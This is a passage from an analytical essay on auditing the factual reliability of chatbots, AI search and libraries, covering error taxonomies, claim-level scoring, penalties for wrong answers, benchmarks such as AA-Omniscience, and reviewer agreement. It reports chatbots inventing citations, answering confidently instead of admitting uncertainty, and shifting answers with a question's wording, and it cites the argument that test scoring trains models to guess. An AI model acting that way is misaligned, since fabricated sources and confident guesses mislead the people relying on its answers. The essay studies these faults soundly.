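The types also overlap. Copilot's answer to a question about bird flu included the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC page from 2006. The Toolkit lists this under outdated sources, but it also fits the definition of an outdated statement. The overlap doesn't matter to a developer looking for problems, but an auditor counting errors could count one sentence twice. The taxonomy therefore needs a rule, such as counting each false statement once and recording the bad source in a separate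 column.

### Keeping truth and sourcing apart

A separate column is also needed because an answer can represent its source faithfully and still be wrong. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. According to the EBU, Copilot had accurately cited a 2023 CBC story. Sweden joined in 2024, which brought the number of members to 32.

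Researchers who study language models often classify such errors by what the text conflicts with. HalluLens, a set of tests that Yejin Bang and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the text the model received, from extrinsic ones, which are inconsistent with its training texts. It treats factual accuracy separately. Copilot's mistake about NATO does not fit these categories well, since the model seems to have followed the page it retrieved. An outside auditor can rarely inspect the training texts, and a reader who gets the wrong number of members is misinformed whatever the cause. For a reference source, it is more useful to ask whether each statement is true and then whether the cited page supports it.

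A system's answers can become more accurate while the sources it links to support them less often. In late 2025 and again in early 2026, the AI startup Oumi tested the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. It used one language model to judge whether each overview was correct and another to check, sentence by sentence, whether the linked pages supported it. Accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent.

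Nine in ten of the newer answers were correct, but 56 percent of those correct answers lacked full support, so about 60 percent of the newer answers were either wrong or not fully supported. On a combined score like the broadcasters' 45 percent, Google's product would almost certainly have got worse, even though more of its answers were correct.

### Faults that older lists barely cover

Charnley's list had no category for citations of nonexistent books, because newspapers and encyclopedias rarely contained them. Invented sources are now a common category of error in chatbots' answers. In the broadcasters' study, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", which is not the name of any official EU policy. Gemini gave web addresses for stories that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK had never published. NRK worried that readers who couldn't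 find the stories would suspect it of quietly removing them.

A dead link does not prove that a source was invented, since a real page may have moved or closed. The auditor can look for the address in a web archive or ask the publisher. The online team at the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, for example, confirmed that several cited stories had never existed. A taxonomy should also separate invented sources from real ones that do not contain the claim, and from those that contain the claim but are unsuitable. Perplexity, for instance, cited a Dutch satirical site on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

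Another newer fault is an answer that changes with the wording of the question. The EBU lists this with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but admits that its examples are only suggestive. In one, ChatGPT's answer to a Canadian broadcaster was that Donald Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity's answer to a Belgian broadcaster was that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The broadcasters used different chatbots as well as different wording, so the comparison cannot show which caused the answers to differ.

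To isolate the effect of wording, an auditor has to put each of two wordings to the same model version several times. The auditor then records the fault against the pair of questions, since either answer might look fine alone. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 benchmark from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, scores chatbots on consistency, meaning whether they give materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. It also scores them on factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. If two contradictory answers concern a fixed fact, at least one of them already counts as a factual error. Recording the inconsistency still helps, because it shows that the error depends on how or when people ask.

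A question can also contain a false premise. Someone might ask why the Jacobites won at Culloden, a battle they lost. A reply describing the Highlanders' courage and the force of their charge could be true in every sentence and still confirm the mistake. Reviewers should therefore record whether the answer corrects the premise, ignores it or accepts it.

Current chatbots are often good at rejecting false stories. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard built questions on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and chatbots mostly debunked them. The AI summaries above search results did worse. In the first phase of its benchmark, which covered 22 questions, Full Fact found that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions.

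Rejecting a true premise should also count as an error. When the broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. An auditor who tests only false premises would give full marks to a chatbot that rejected every premise, so some test questions should contain surprising premises that are true.

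The astronaut answer also showed misplaced confidence. Older lists of errors cover this poorly because an encyclopedia is written in one even tone, and readers expect its editors to have checked the facts. With a chatbot, the auditor can compare how certain the answer sounds with how certain the evidence was when it was given. For a question about a recent earthquake, "About 3,000 people died, but officials were still counting" may be a better answer than a single exact number. The auditor should record this judgement separately from whether the answer is true, since a confident answer can be right by luck.

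### Splitting an answer into claims

A reviewer who gives a 400-word answer one grade has to weigh a wrong date against many correct statements. Claim-level checking avoids this by grading each claim separately. Sewon Min and colleagues made the approach well known in 2023 with FActScore, which they tried on biographies. For each biography, they divided the text into short facts and calculated

score = (facts that the reference text supports) / (all facts in the answer),

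then averaged the scores over all the biographies. The reference text was Wikipedia, and the ChatGPT of the time scored 58 percent. Models have changed completely since then, but the method remains in use.

One reviewer might split the sentence "The Battle of Culloden, fought near Inverness on 16 April 1745, ended the Jacobite rising led by Charles Edward Stuart" into four claims, about the place, the date, the end of the rising and its leader. The year should be 1746, so the sentence scores 75 percent. A reviewer who splits the date into a day and a year gets five claims and a score of 80 percent. Comparing sources therefore requires using the same splitting rules for both, and an auditor should publish those rules with examples.

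FActScore also had a weakness that its successors tried to repair. A chatbot that writes one safe fact about Dirac scores 100 percent. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called SAFE, which rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant ones and checks the rest by web search. They combined the share of correct claims with a measure of how much the answer covers. If S claims are supported, N are not, and a reader wants about K facts,

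P = S/(S + N),  R = min(S/K, 1),  F = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose K is 20. An answer with five claims, all correct, has P = 1 but R = 0.25, and scores 0.40. An answer with 23 correct claims out of 25 scores 0.96. The formula rewards useful length, but it counts all true facts equally, so an answer about Dirac could earn full marks for coverage without mentioning quantum mechanics. A list of required points, agreed in advance, guards better against omissions.

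Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer published VeriScore the same year. It extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out advice and opinions, which suits chatbots because their answers mix all three.

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide an error in how the claims are connected. The German broadcaster ZDF found that Copilot had implied a causal link between Musk's resignation as an adviser to Trump and the reaction to his alleged salute. Both events happened, so a careless split produces two true claims and omits the false one about cause. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the three audits found that chatbots can get facts right and still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement. After checking the claims, a reviewer needs to reread the whole answer and ask what an ordinary reader would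 conclude from it.

### Errors per entry, per claim and per answer

The same errors can produce very different error rates, depending on what the auditor divides by. *Nature* divided by entries and reported about four faults per Wikipedia entry. FActScore divides by claims, and the broadcasters reported the share of answers with at least one significant issue.

Imagine 100 answers with 30 claims each, of which 60 claims are false. That is 0.6 errors per answer, and 2 percent of claims. If each claim has a 2 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is

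1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45,

or about 45 percent. With ten claims per answer it would be 18 percent, and with a hundred, 87 percent. A company could truthfully advertise that 98 percent of its chatbot's statements are correct while a critic truthfully reported that nearly half of its answers contain an error.

The calculation shows how a small error rate per claim can become a large error rate per answer, but its match with the broadcasters' 45 percent is a coincidence. The broadcasters did not count claims, and their figure includes missing sources and poor context but leaves out minor errors.

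Real errors are not independent, either. If the 60 false claims came in groups of three, only 20 of the 100 answers would contain one. We can use the newspaper studies to check how much errors cluster. If errors fell on stories at random, with an average of m per story, about 1 − e⁻ᵐ of the stories would contain at least one. Maier's 2005 study found 1.36 errors per story, according to a table that Stray reproduces, so the formula gives 74 percent, but the actual share was 61 percent. For Tillinghast's 0.91 errors per story, the formula gives 60 percent, compared with the 47 percent he found. Some stories evidently attracted several complaints, whether because they were worse, longer or about people quicker to complain. Chatbot errors probably cluster too, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get a whole paragraph wrong.

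Large totals can mislead in the other direction. An analysis reported in the Miami Herald estimated that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, based on an accuracy of about nine in ten and Google's more than five trillion searches a year. With that many searches, the total would be alarming at almost any error rate. The estimate also assumes that people's searches are about as hard as the test questions.

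The denominator should depend on how people use the source. Someone who takes one date from a long answer about Culloden needs the error rate per claim, preferably for dates. The share of answers with a serious error is more relevant to someone following instructions for casting a mail ballot, because every step has to be right. If auditors publish the number of answers, claims and errors of each type and severity, readers can calculate either rate.

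## Scoring wrong answers, refusals and referrals

A source that declines every question makes no errors but is useless. Before scoring a source, an auditor therefore has to decide how much credit to give for a refusal and for a referral to another source. Childers, writing in Allen, had the impression that library researchers mostly settled this ad hoc. Their studies needed a rule, and few libraries had a clear policy on what the reference desk should deliver.

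### A fifteen-point scale

In the 1989 test at Illinois State University, undergraduates questioned 19 librarians in 190 encounters. Elzy, Nourie and colleagues scored these encounters from the student's point of view in *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library* (1991). A complete and correct answer scored highest. Leading the student to the right source scored lower, and pointing the student towards it scored lower still. A wrong answer scored lowest.

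| Result for the student | Points | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct answer | 15 | 58 |
| Led or directed to sources that held the answer | 11–14 | 50 |
| Referral to a person or source that supplied the answer | 10 | 3 |
| Partial answer | 9 | 7 |
| Suitable referral to the catalogue or another floor | 8 | 10 |
| No answer and no suggestion | 5 | 18 |
| Unsuitable referral | 3 | 10 |
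| Unsuitable sources | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 10 |
| Too little information to score | – | 8 |

Librarians gave a complete and correct answer in 58 encounters, or 30.5 percent. But many academic librarians see their job as showing students where to look. If every score of 10 or more is a pass, 111 encounters pass, or 58 percent. Accepting suitable referrals to the catalogue or another floor raises the figure to 64 percent, and accepting partial answers raises it to 67 percent. A newspaper could truthfully report that the desk succeeded less than a third of the time or about two thirds of the time. (All these percentages count the eight unscored encounters as failures. Leaving them out adds one to three points.)

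Elzy and colleagues scored wrong answers as zero only because negative numbers would have complicated the data processing. They thought it more logical to score "no answer" as zero and give negative scores to wrong answers and unsuitable referrals. On the scale they used, a librarian who never answered or suggested anything would have averaged 5 points out of 15.

Moving the zero would not have changed the comparison between librarians, however. Subtracting 5 from every score puts a wrong answer at −5, but it also lowers every librarian's average by 5, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking depends on the size of the gaps between scores. On the Illinois scale, a complete answer scores 10 points more than no answer and a wrong answer scores 5 points less, so the penalty for a wrong answer is half the reward for a complete one.

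Childers compares this scale with one that Gers and Seward published in 1985 for public libraries, which ranked a wrong answer above giving no answer and not directing the user elsewhere. A librarian who knew neither the answer nor where to send the user would therefore score higher by guessing, even if the guess was wrong.

### Wrong answers or no answers

The penalty for wrong answers matters more if they are common, and library researchers disagreed about how common they were. Childers thought that library staff failed mostly by turning questions away, whereas Hernon and McClure had found that staff gave wrong information in a quarter of all inquiries.

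Whether the Illinois results support Childers depends on how bad referrals are scored. Only 10 of 190 encounters (5 percent) ended in a wrong answer, but in another 26 the librarian sent the student to an unsuitable place or source. Together these make 36 encounters (19 percent), twice as many as the 18 in which the librarian found nothing and suggested nothing. If Hernon and McClure counted some useless directions as wrong information, the two studies are not far apart. When a scoring sheet has only "right", "wrong" and "no answer", the scorer must put a bad referral under one of them, and that choice can determine which kind of failure looks typical.

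Bad referrals also waste users' time, because a student the librarian sends to the wrong floor has to discover the mistake before asking anyone else.

### What a guess is worth

Tests of language models, such as SimpleQA, commonly grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. But many leaderboards publish only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero.

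Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to make things up. Their argument has two parts. First, a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones of the same kind, such as the birthdays of obscure people, will produce some false ones for purely statistical reasons. Second, developers tune their models to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing, so the models guess like students facing hard exam questions. They propose changing how the main existing tests are scored, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

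The size of the penalty determines when a guess pays. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p).

This is above zero when

p > k/(1 + k).

With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the auditor sets

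k = t/(1 − t),

because k/(1 + k) then equals t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent, a penalty of 3 to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 to 90 percent.

Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 questions. Chatbot A answers them all, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Chatbot B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
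|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1/7 | 12.5% | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 10 |

A scores higher on accuracy alone, but B scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds one seventh of a point. If the two chatbots do equally well on the 60 questions that B answers, A's lead comes from guessing at the other 40. It got 5 of those right and 35 wrong, and few people would want to consult a reference source that is wrong that often.

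The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much the reader could lose by it. Someone settling an argument about Culloden loses little from a wrong date, so a threshold of 50 percent may be reasonable. A voter who gets the wrong ballot deadline could miss the chance to vote, but if the model abstains, the voter only has to call the election office, so a threshold of 90 percent or more makes sense. If auditors publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, readers can apply their own penalty.

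Referrals can go into the same calculation. If a useful referral is worth r points, answering is better than referring only when

p > (k + r)/(1 + k).

On the Illinois scale, answering has a higher expected score than saying nothing when the librarian's confidence is above one third. If the librarian could instead make a referral worth 10 points, the threshold rises to two thirds. Elzy and colleagues cite work by Charles Bunge that helps in choosing r, the value of a referral. When busy librarians only directed users to suitable sources, the users got a correct answer 47 percent of the time, so such a referral is worth roughly half an answer. The figure was 65 percent when librarians who were not busy helped with the search.

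Some tests try to avoid choosing a penalty by counting only the questions that the model attempted. By this measure A scores 60 percent and B 92 percent, but a chatbot that answered one easy question and declined the other 99 would score 100. The F-score, another measure that SimpleQA uses, combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. For n questions, m attempts and c correct answers it is

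F = 2c/(n + m),

which gives A 0.60 and B 0.69. One more guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is greater than F/2. The F-score therefore never asks for more than 50 percent confidence, and it asks for less from a weak model than from a strong one.

A penalty for wrong answers can help a model decide which questions to decline only if its confidence is related to whether it is right. A model may also abstain more often when the instructions mention a penalty without applying the stated confidence threshold, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws in its title. An auditor can check for this by stating several thresholds in turn. For example, the answers that the model gives at a threshold of 75 percent but withholds at 90 should be right at least 75 percent of the time.

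### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions in 42 subjects, from law and medicine to software. A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. The models answer without search or other tools, so the test measures what they can recall.

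Each model receives an instruction to say so if it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions).

A wrong answer thus loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50 percent. But the instruction to the models doesn't mention this. A model that answers only when its confidence is at least 80 percent has followed the instruction sensibly, yet it lowers its expected score by declining questions at 60 or 70 percent confidence.

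The grading is stricter than the one Childers recommended for librarians. In one example given to the grader, the question is which software release introduced a feature. The correct answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" is marked incorrect. In another, the model says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader is told to mark the question as not attempted. On the Illinois scale, offering two names to look up might have earned some credit as a partial answer or a referral, but on AA-Omniscience it scores zero, the same as a bare refusal.

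Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, each with 39 percent correct, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8 because it gave fewer wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers. No tested model came close to declining every question, and the one that declined most often still attempted 42 percent of them.

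GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the questions it did not get right, even though the instructions favoured abstention. Telling a model that a wrong answer is worse than abstaining was evidently not enough to stop it from guessing. This fits Kalai and colleagues' claim that models learn to guess in training, but it does not show that test scores were the cause.

Later in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points while rarely declining a question. It led mainly because of its higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4, which puts it at about 53 percent correct and therefore about 40 percent wrong.

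In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 questions, all private, and each model answers them once. Most models score lower on it because the easy questions are gone, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

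Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Command A+ at 14 percent.

The name of that last measure is misleading. The measure is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it shows how often the model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. This can make a better-informed model look worse. If two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions, the one that gets 50 right has a rate of 40 percent and the one that gets 70 right has a rate of 67 percent.

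The published figures are enough to work out roughly what two of the leading models did with each 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58.5 | 4.5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | about 69% |

These two models resemble the imaginary chatbots A and B. Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon, but also about five times as many wrong ones. It scores higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. On this evidence, Carbon is the better choice for a reader who won't check the answers elsewhere. The low rates for Carbon and Argon show that a model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

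Argon's 4 percent needs the same care. Argon rarely gives a false answer, but it leaves at least half the questions without a fully correct one. Its net score was outside the top three, which it would have reached by answering more than about 49 percent of the questions correctly.

The company's overall ranking of AI models, which covers many other abilities, gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the avoidance of hallucination 5 percent, instead of using the net score. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points, a third of what this test can contribute. That is generous, but the weighting does penalize guessing in a widely read general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had urged.

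These scores describe models without search. A chatbot with search can look up information it lacks, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that can detect gaps in their knowledge are well suited to this. An auditor still has to test the finished product with search on, because its answers then also depend on the pages it finds.

### Following the links

A librarian often gives a referral instead of an answer, while a chatbot gives a citation along with its answer. Readers can use a good link to catch a wrong answer, but a bad link makes the answer look as if someone had checked it.

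Library researchers disagreed about how to score referrals. Many librarians thought it irresponsible to send a user to a source without knowing that it held the answer. In a 1978 study, Childers therefore asked each question of the outside source the library recommended, and scored the library on the reply. Auditors can treat links the same way, by opening each one and checking whether the page exists and, if so, whether it supports the claim.

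An audit needs separate counts of the links that support their claims and the claims that have supporting links. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 links, of which 90 open and 72 lead to pages that support the claim. Then 80 percent of the working links support their claims, but only 72 percent of all the links do. Neither figure covers claims with no link. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang measured both kinds of failure in a study of four AI search engines. About 75 percent of the citations supported their sentence, but only about 52 percent of the sentences were fully supported by citations.

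In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight search tools could identify the source of a passage. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the test that March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article, choosing excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address.

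The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 percent of the queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37 percent and Grok 3 on 94 percent. ChatGPT named the wrong article in 134 of 200 queries, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Unlike the other tools, Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

The paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right and more wrong answers than their free counterparts because they declined to answer less often. Whether they are better reference sources therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

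Some of the faults matter more to publishers than to readers. CJR criticises the tools for linking to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL, which deprives the original publisher of credit and visits. A reader who follows such a link can still check the claim, so an audit of a reference source could accept it. Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's home page, which is less helpful because the reader still has to find the article.

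The 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often these tools get citations wrong in ordinary use. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and the researchers ran each query only once per tool. The tested versions are also obsolete. Grok 3 was still in beta, and the other products now use models several generations newer. The result is still a good example of tools guessing when they should have declined to answer.

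Oumi's newer test of Google's AI Overviews, run before Google released Gemini 4, found a different fault. The links did not always fully support the text, even when the answer was correct. A link checker can find dead pages, but someone has to read a working page to see whether it supports the text.

### Librarians test the chatbots

Librarians have also tested chatbots on questions they received from users, and scored the answers by their own rules. For *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?* (2023), the music librarian Katie Lai gave ChatGPT 58 emails that users had sent to a library at McGill University in Montreal between September 2022 and February 2023. She used the free version of 13 February 2023, which could not search the web and whose training data ended in September 2021. She rated each answer from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) for completeness, accuracy and further assistance,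 which included referrals.

ChatGPT averaged 2.07 out of 3, with 2.52 for completeness, 1.91 for further assistance and 1.79 for accuracy. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, the average is only about halfway up the scale, and the accuracy rating only 40 percent of the way. Lai's counts are clearer: nine answers were entirely correct, 28 mixed correct and incorrect information, and 21 contained nothing correct.

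A confident wrong answer can also earn points on this scale. One user asked about the first performance of Beethoven's fifth piano concerto. ChatGPT described early private performances for which Lai found no evidence, and cited a recording that she could not find. The answer got the lowest rating for accuracy and further assistance but full marks for completeness, because it addressed the whole question. "I don't know, ask a music librarian" would have served the user better, and would have scored well above a wrong answer on the Illinois scale.

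ChatGPT's referrals were often as bad as its factual answers. It sent users to departments that did not exist, and gave the Montreal Neurological Institute's phone number as the alumni office's. When a user suggested a book for the library to buy, ChatGPT correctly recommended a form but invented the form's address.

Lai found a statistically significant association between the difficulty of a question and the quality of further assistance, and took it to mean that harder questions got better referrals. Her averages do not support this, because the three simplest questions all got full marks and the averages for harder ones ranged from 1.69 to 2.00. The test she used detects an association but not its direction.

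At Rider University in New Jersey, Sharon Whitfield and Sharon Yang gave four chatbots 28 questions that users had sent to the library's chat service in 2023 and 2024. Both researchers rated every answer for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness, giving up to ten points for each. Shen's *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions* (2026) reports the totals out of 1,120. Gemini got 592, ChatGPT 4.0 got 542, ChatGPT 3.5 got 502 and Copilot got 433.

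The ranking gives equal weight to accuracy, relevance, instructiveness and friendliness, so an entirely false answer can still earn 30 points out of 40. The chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy or instructiveness. They did differ in relevance, where Gemini was best, and in friendliness, where Copilot was best despite coming last overall.

The Illinois researchers were right to score manner and accuracy separately. The correlation between the students' ratings of a librarian's manner and the accuracy of the answers was only about 0.25, so a friendly librarian was not much more likely to be right. Chatbots are courteous almost by default, so points for friendliness will tend to raise their total scores without showing whether their answers are reliable.

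*The Washington Post* ran a larger comparison in August 2025. Three librarians scored nine AI tools on their answers to 30 questions. The questions targeted weak spots such as recent events and specialised sources, which lowered the scores. Google's AI Mode came first with about 60 points out of 100, and ChatGPT with GPT-5 followed with about 55.

Newer models have replaced the versions used in all three tests. ChatGPT's 2023 version could not search the web or McGill's catalogue, which accounts for many of its failures on questions about particular books. None of the three tests scored librarians' answers to the same questions by the same rules, although Lai recommended this for future work. Nine fully correct answers out of 58 is a poor result, but librarians at Illinois State gave a complete and correct answer in fewer than a third of encounters.

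## Checking the reviewers and the answer key

A reviewer for *Nature* wrongly said that Britannica should change "Crotone" to "Crotona", and *Nature* counted this as a fault in Britannica. *Nature* had not asked its reviewers for sources because that would have been "simply too time consuming", according to notes that Encyclopædia Britannica quotes.

Experts, writers of answer keys, and machine graders (language models that auditors use to judge answers) all make such mistakes. These mistakes distort an audit most when the source is accurate, because the reviewer then has few real errors to find and many correct statements to object to.

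### When false alarms outnumber errors

Let e be the share of claims that are false, s the chance that a reviewer catches a false claim, and f the chance that the reviewer flags a correct one. The reviewer flags a share s of the false claims and a share f of the correct ones, which make up 1 − e of the text. The flagged share is therefore

q = e·s + (1 − e)·f.

Suppose that 2 percent of claims are false, and that the reviewer flags 80 percent of the false claims and 3 percent of the correct ones. Among 1,000 claims, the reviewer flags 16 of the 20 false ones and about 29 of the 980 correct ones. The measured error rate is then about 4.5 percent, more than double the true rate, and nearly two thirds of the flagged claims are correct.

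| True error rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 88% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 25% |
| 30% | 26.1% | 8% |

This reviewer makes a very accurate source look several times worse than it is, and a poor source look slightly better. The reviewer's false alarms and missed errors cancel out when the source's true error rate is e = f/(f + 1 − s), which is 13 percent here.

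*Nature* was right that treating two sources alike protects their ranking. If two sources have error rates e₁ and e₂, and s and f are the same for both,

q₂ − q₁ = (s − f)(e₂ − e₁),

so the worse source gets the higher flagged rate as long as the reviewer flags false claims more often than correct ones. But the ratio moves towards one. Sources with true error rates of 2 and 4 percent get flagged rates of 4.5 and 6.1 percent, so the one with twice as many errors appears to have only a third more. *Nature* reported a gap of about that size. Nobody measured its reviewers' s and f, so the true gap is unknown.

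The ranking is reliable only if f, the rate at which reviewers wrongly flag correct claims, is the same for both sources. If a reviewer who dislikes chatbot prose wrongly flags 5 percent of a chatbot's correct claims and 3 percent of an encyclopedia's, their measured error rates will be 6.5 and 4.5 percent even when both have a true error rate of 2 percent.

An auditor who knows s and f can work backwards to the true rate:

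e = (q − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to machine graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have judged. In one of their examples, the grader catches 70 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. People then have to label about 200 answers to get a confidence interval 10 points wide.

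An interval that wide is no use for a source with an error rate of 2 percent. In the worked example, an auditor who estimated f at 2 percent instead of 3 would calculate an error rate of 3.3 percent, and one who estimated it at 4 percent would calculate 0.7 percent. To measure f to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 correct claims. For an accurate source, it is usually easier to have a person recheck every flagged claim (45 in the example), plus a random sample of the unflagged claims to estimate how many errors the reviewer missed.

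### Agreement between reviewers

An auditor can learn something about reviewers' reliability without knowing the truth, by giving the same claims to two of them. Suppose that reviewers A and B each judge 100 claims:

| | B flags | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A accepts | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 claims, which sounds excellent. But if each had flagged ten claims at random, they would on average have agreed on 82, flagging the same claim once and accepting the same claim 81 times. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, allows for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

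κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table supports the lower figure, since A and B flagged 14 claims between them but both flagged only six.

When one verdict is rare, kappa is often lower even though agreement is high. In *AMNESIA* (2026), three language models checked whether 900 titles fitted their assigned categories. They agreed 95.5 percent of the time on average, but a version of kappa for three or more judges was only 0.73. The human checker had rejected only 30 of the 900 titles.

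Neither number measures correctness, because two historians who learned the same wrong date from the same textbook will agree perfectly. But disagreement is a useful warning. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested models that look for unstated references to laws in French court decisions. Seven of nine models raised false alarms significantly more often on the cases that had divided the legal experts. An auditor should therefore keep a record of which claims divided the reviewers, even after resolving the disagreements.

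### Settling disputes

When two reviewers disagree about a claim, a third can decide. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phones, shows how to do this. Two experts judged 200 of the agents' outputs without seeing the model's name, the automated scores or each other's verdicts. The researchers calculated the experts' agreement before bringing in a third. If the two had conferred first, their agreement would not have shown how reliable each was alone. Even with 198 complete pairs of verdicts, the 95 percent interval for kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ran from 0.69 to 0.85, and for the 40 borderline cases from 0.57 to 0.91.

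A third reviewer helps a great deal if the three make their mistakes independently. Suppose again that each reviewer catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 3 percent of correct ones. The first two then disagree on about 63 of 1,000 claims. After the third votes on those, the panel has caught about 18 of the 20 false claims and wrongly flagged only about three correct ones. The share of claims flagged falls from 4.5 percent with one reviewer to about 2.1 percent, close to the true rate of 2 percent. Reviewers with the same training will do worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

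Requiring evidence addresses some of those shared mistakes. A reviewer who flags a claim should cite a source that contradicts it, and the third reviewer should read that source. Looking up Crotone in a gazetteer would probably have ended the complaint. The rule adds little work because reviewers document only the claims they flag.

Before releasing the results, the auditor should also give the source's publisher a right of reply by sending it a list of the alleged errors, the evidence for them, and a deadline for answering. *Nature* and Britannica both handled this badly. *Nature* says that after publication it sent Britannica every comment behind its error counts and asked for specific complaints, but received none. Britannica then published its rebuttal, and *Nature* complained that it had no chance to respond first. An earlier exchange could have settled simple matters such as the date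 of one of Chandrasekhar's books, for which Britannica said it had a solid source.

A publisher will dispute false alarms but has little reason to report errors that the reviewers missed. The third reviewer should therefore rule on each reply, and every source should get the same chance to reply. For Wikipedia, which has no company editors, an auditor can post the list on the articles' talk pages.

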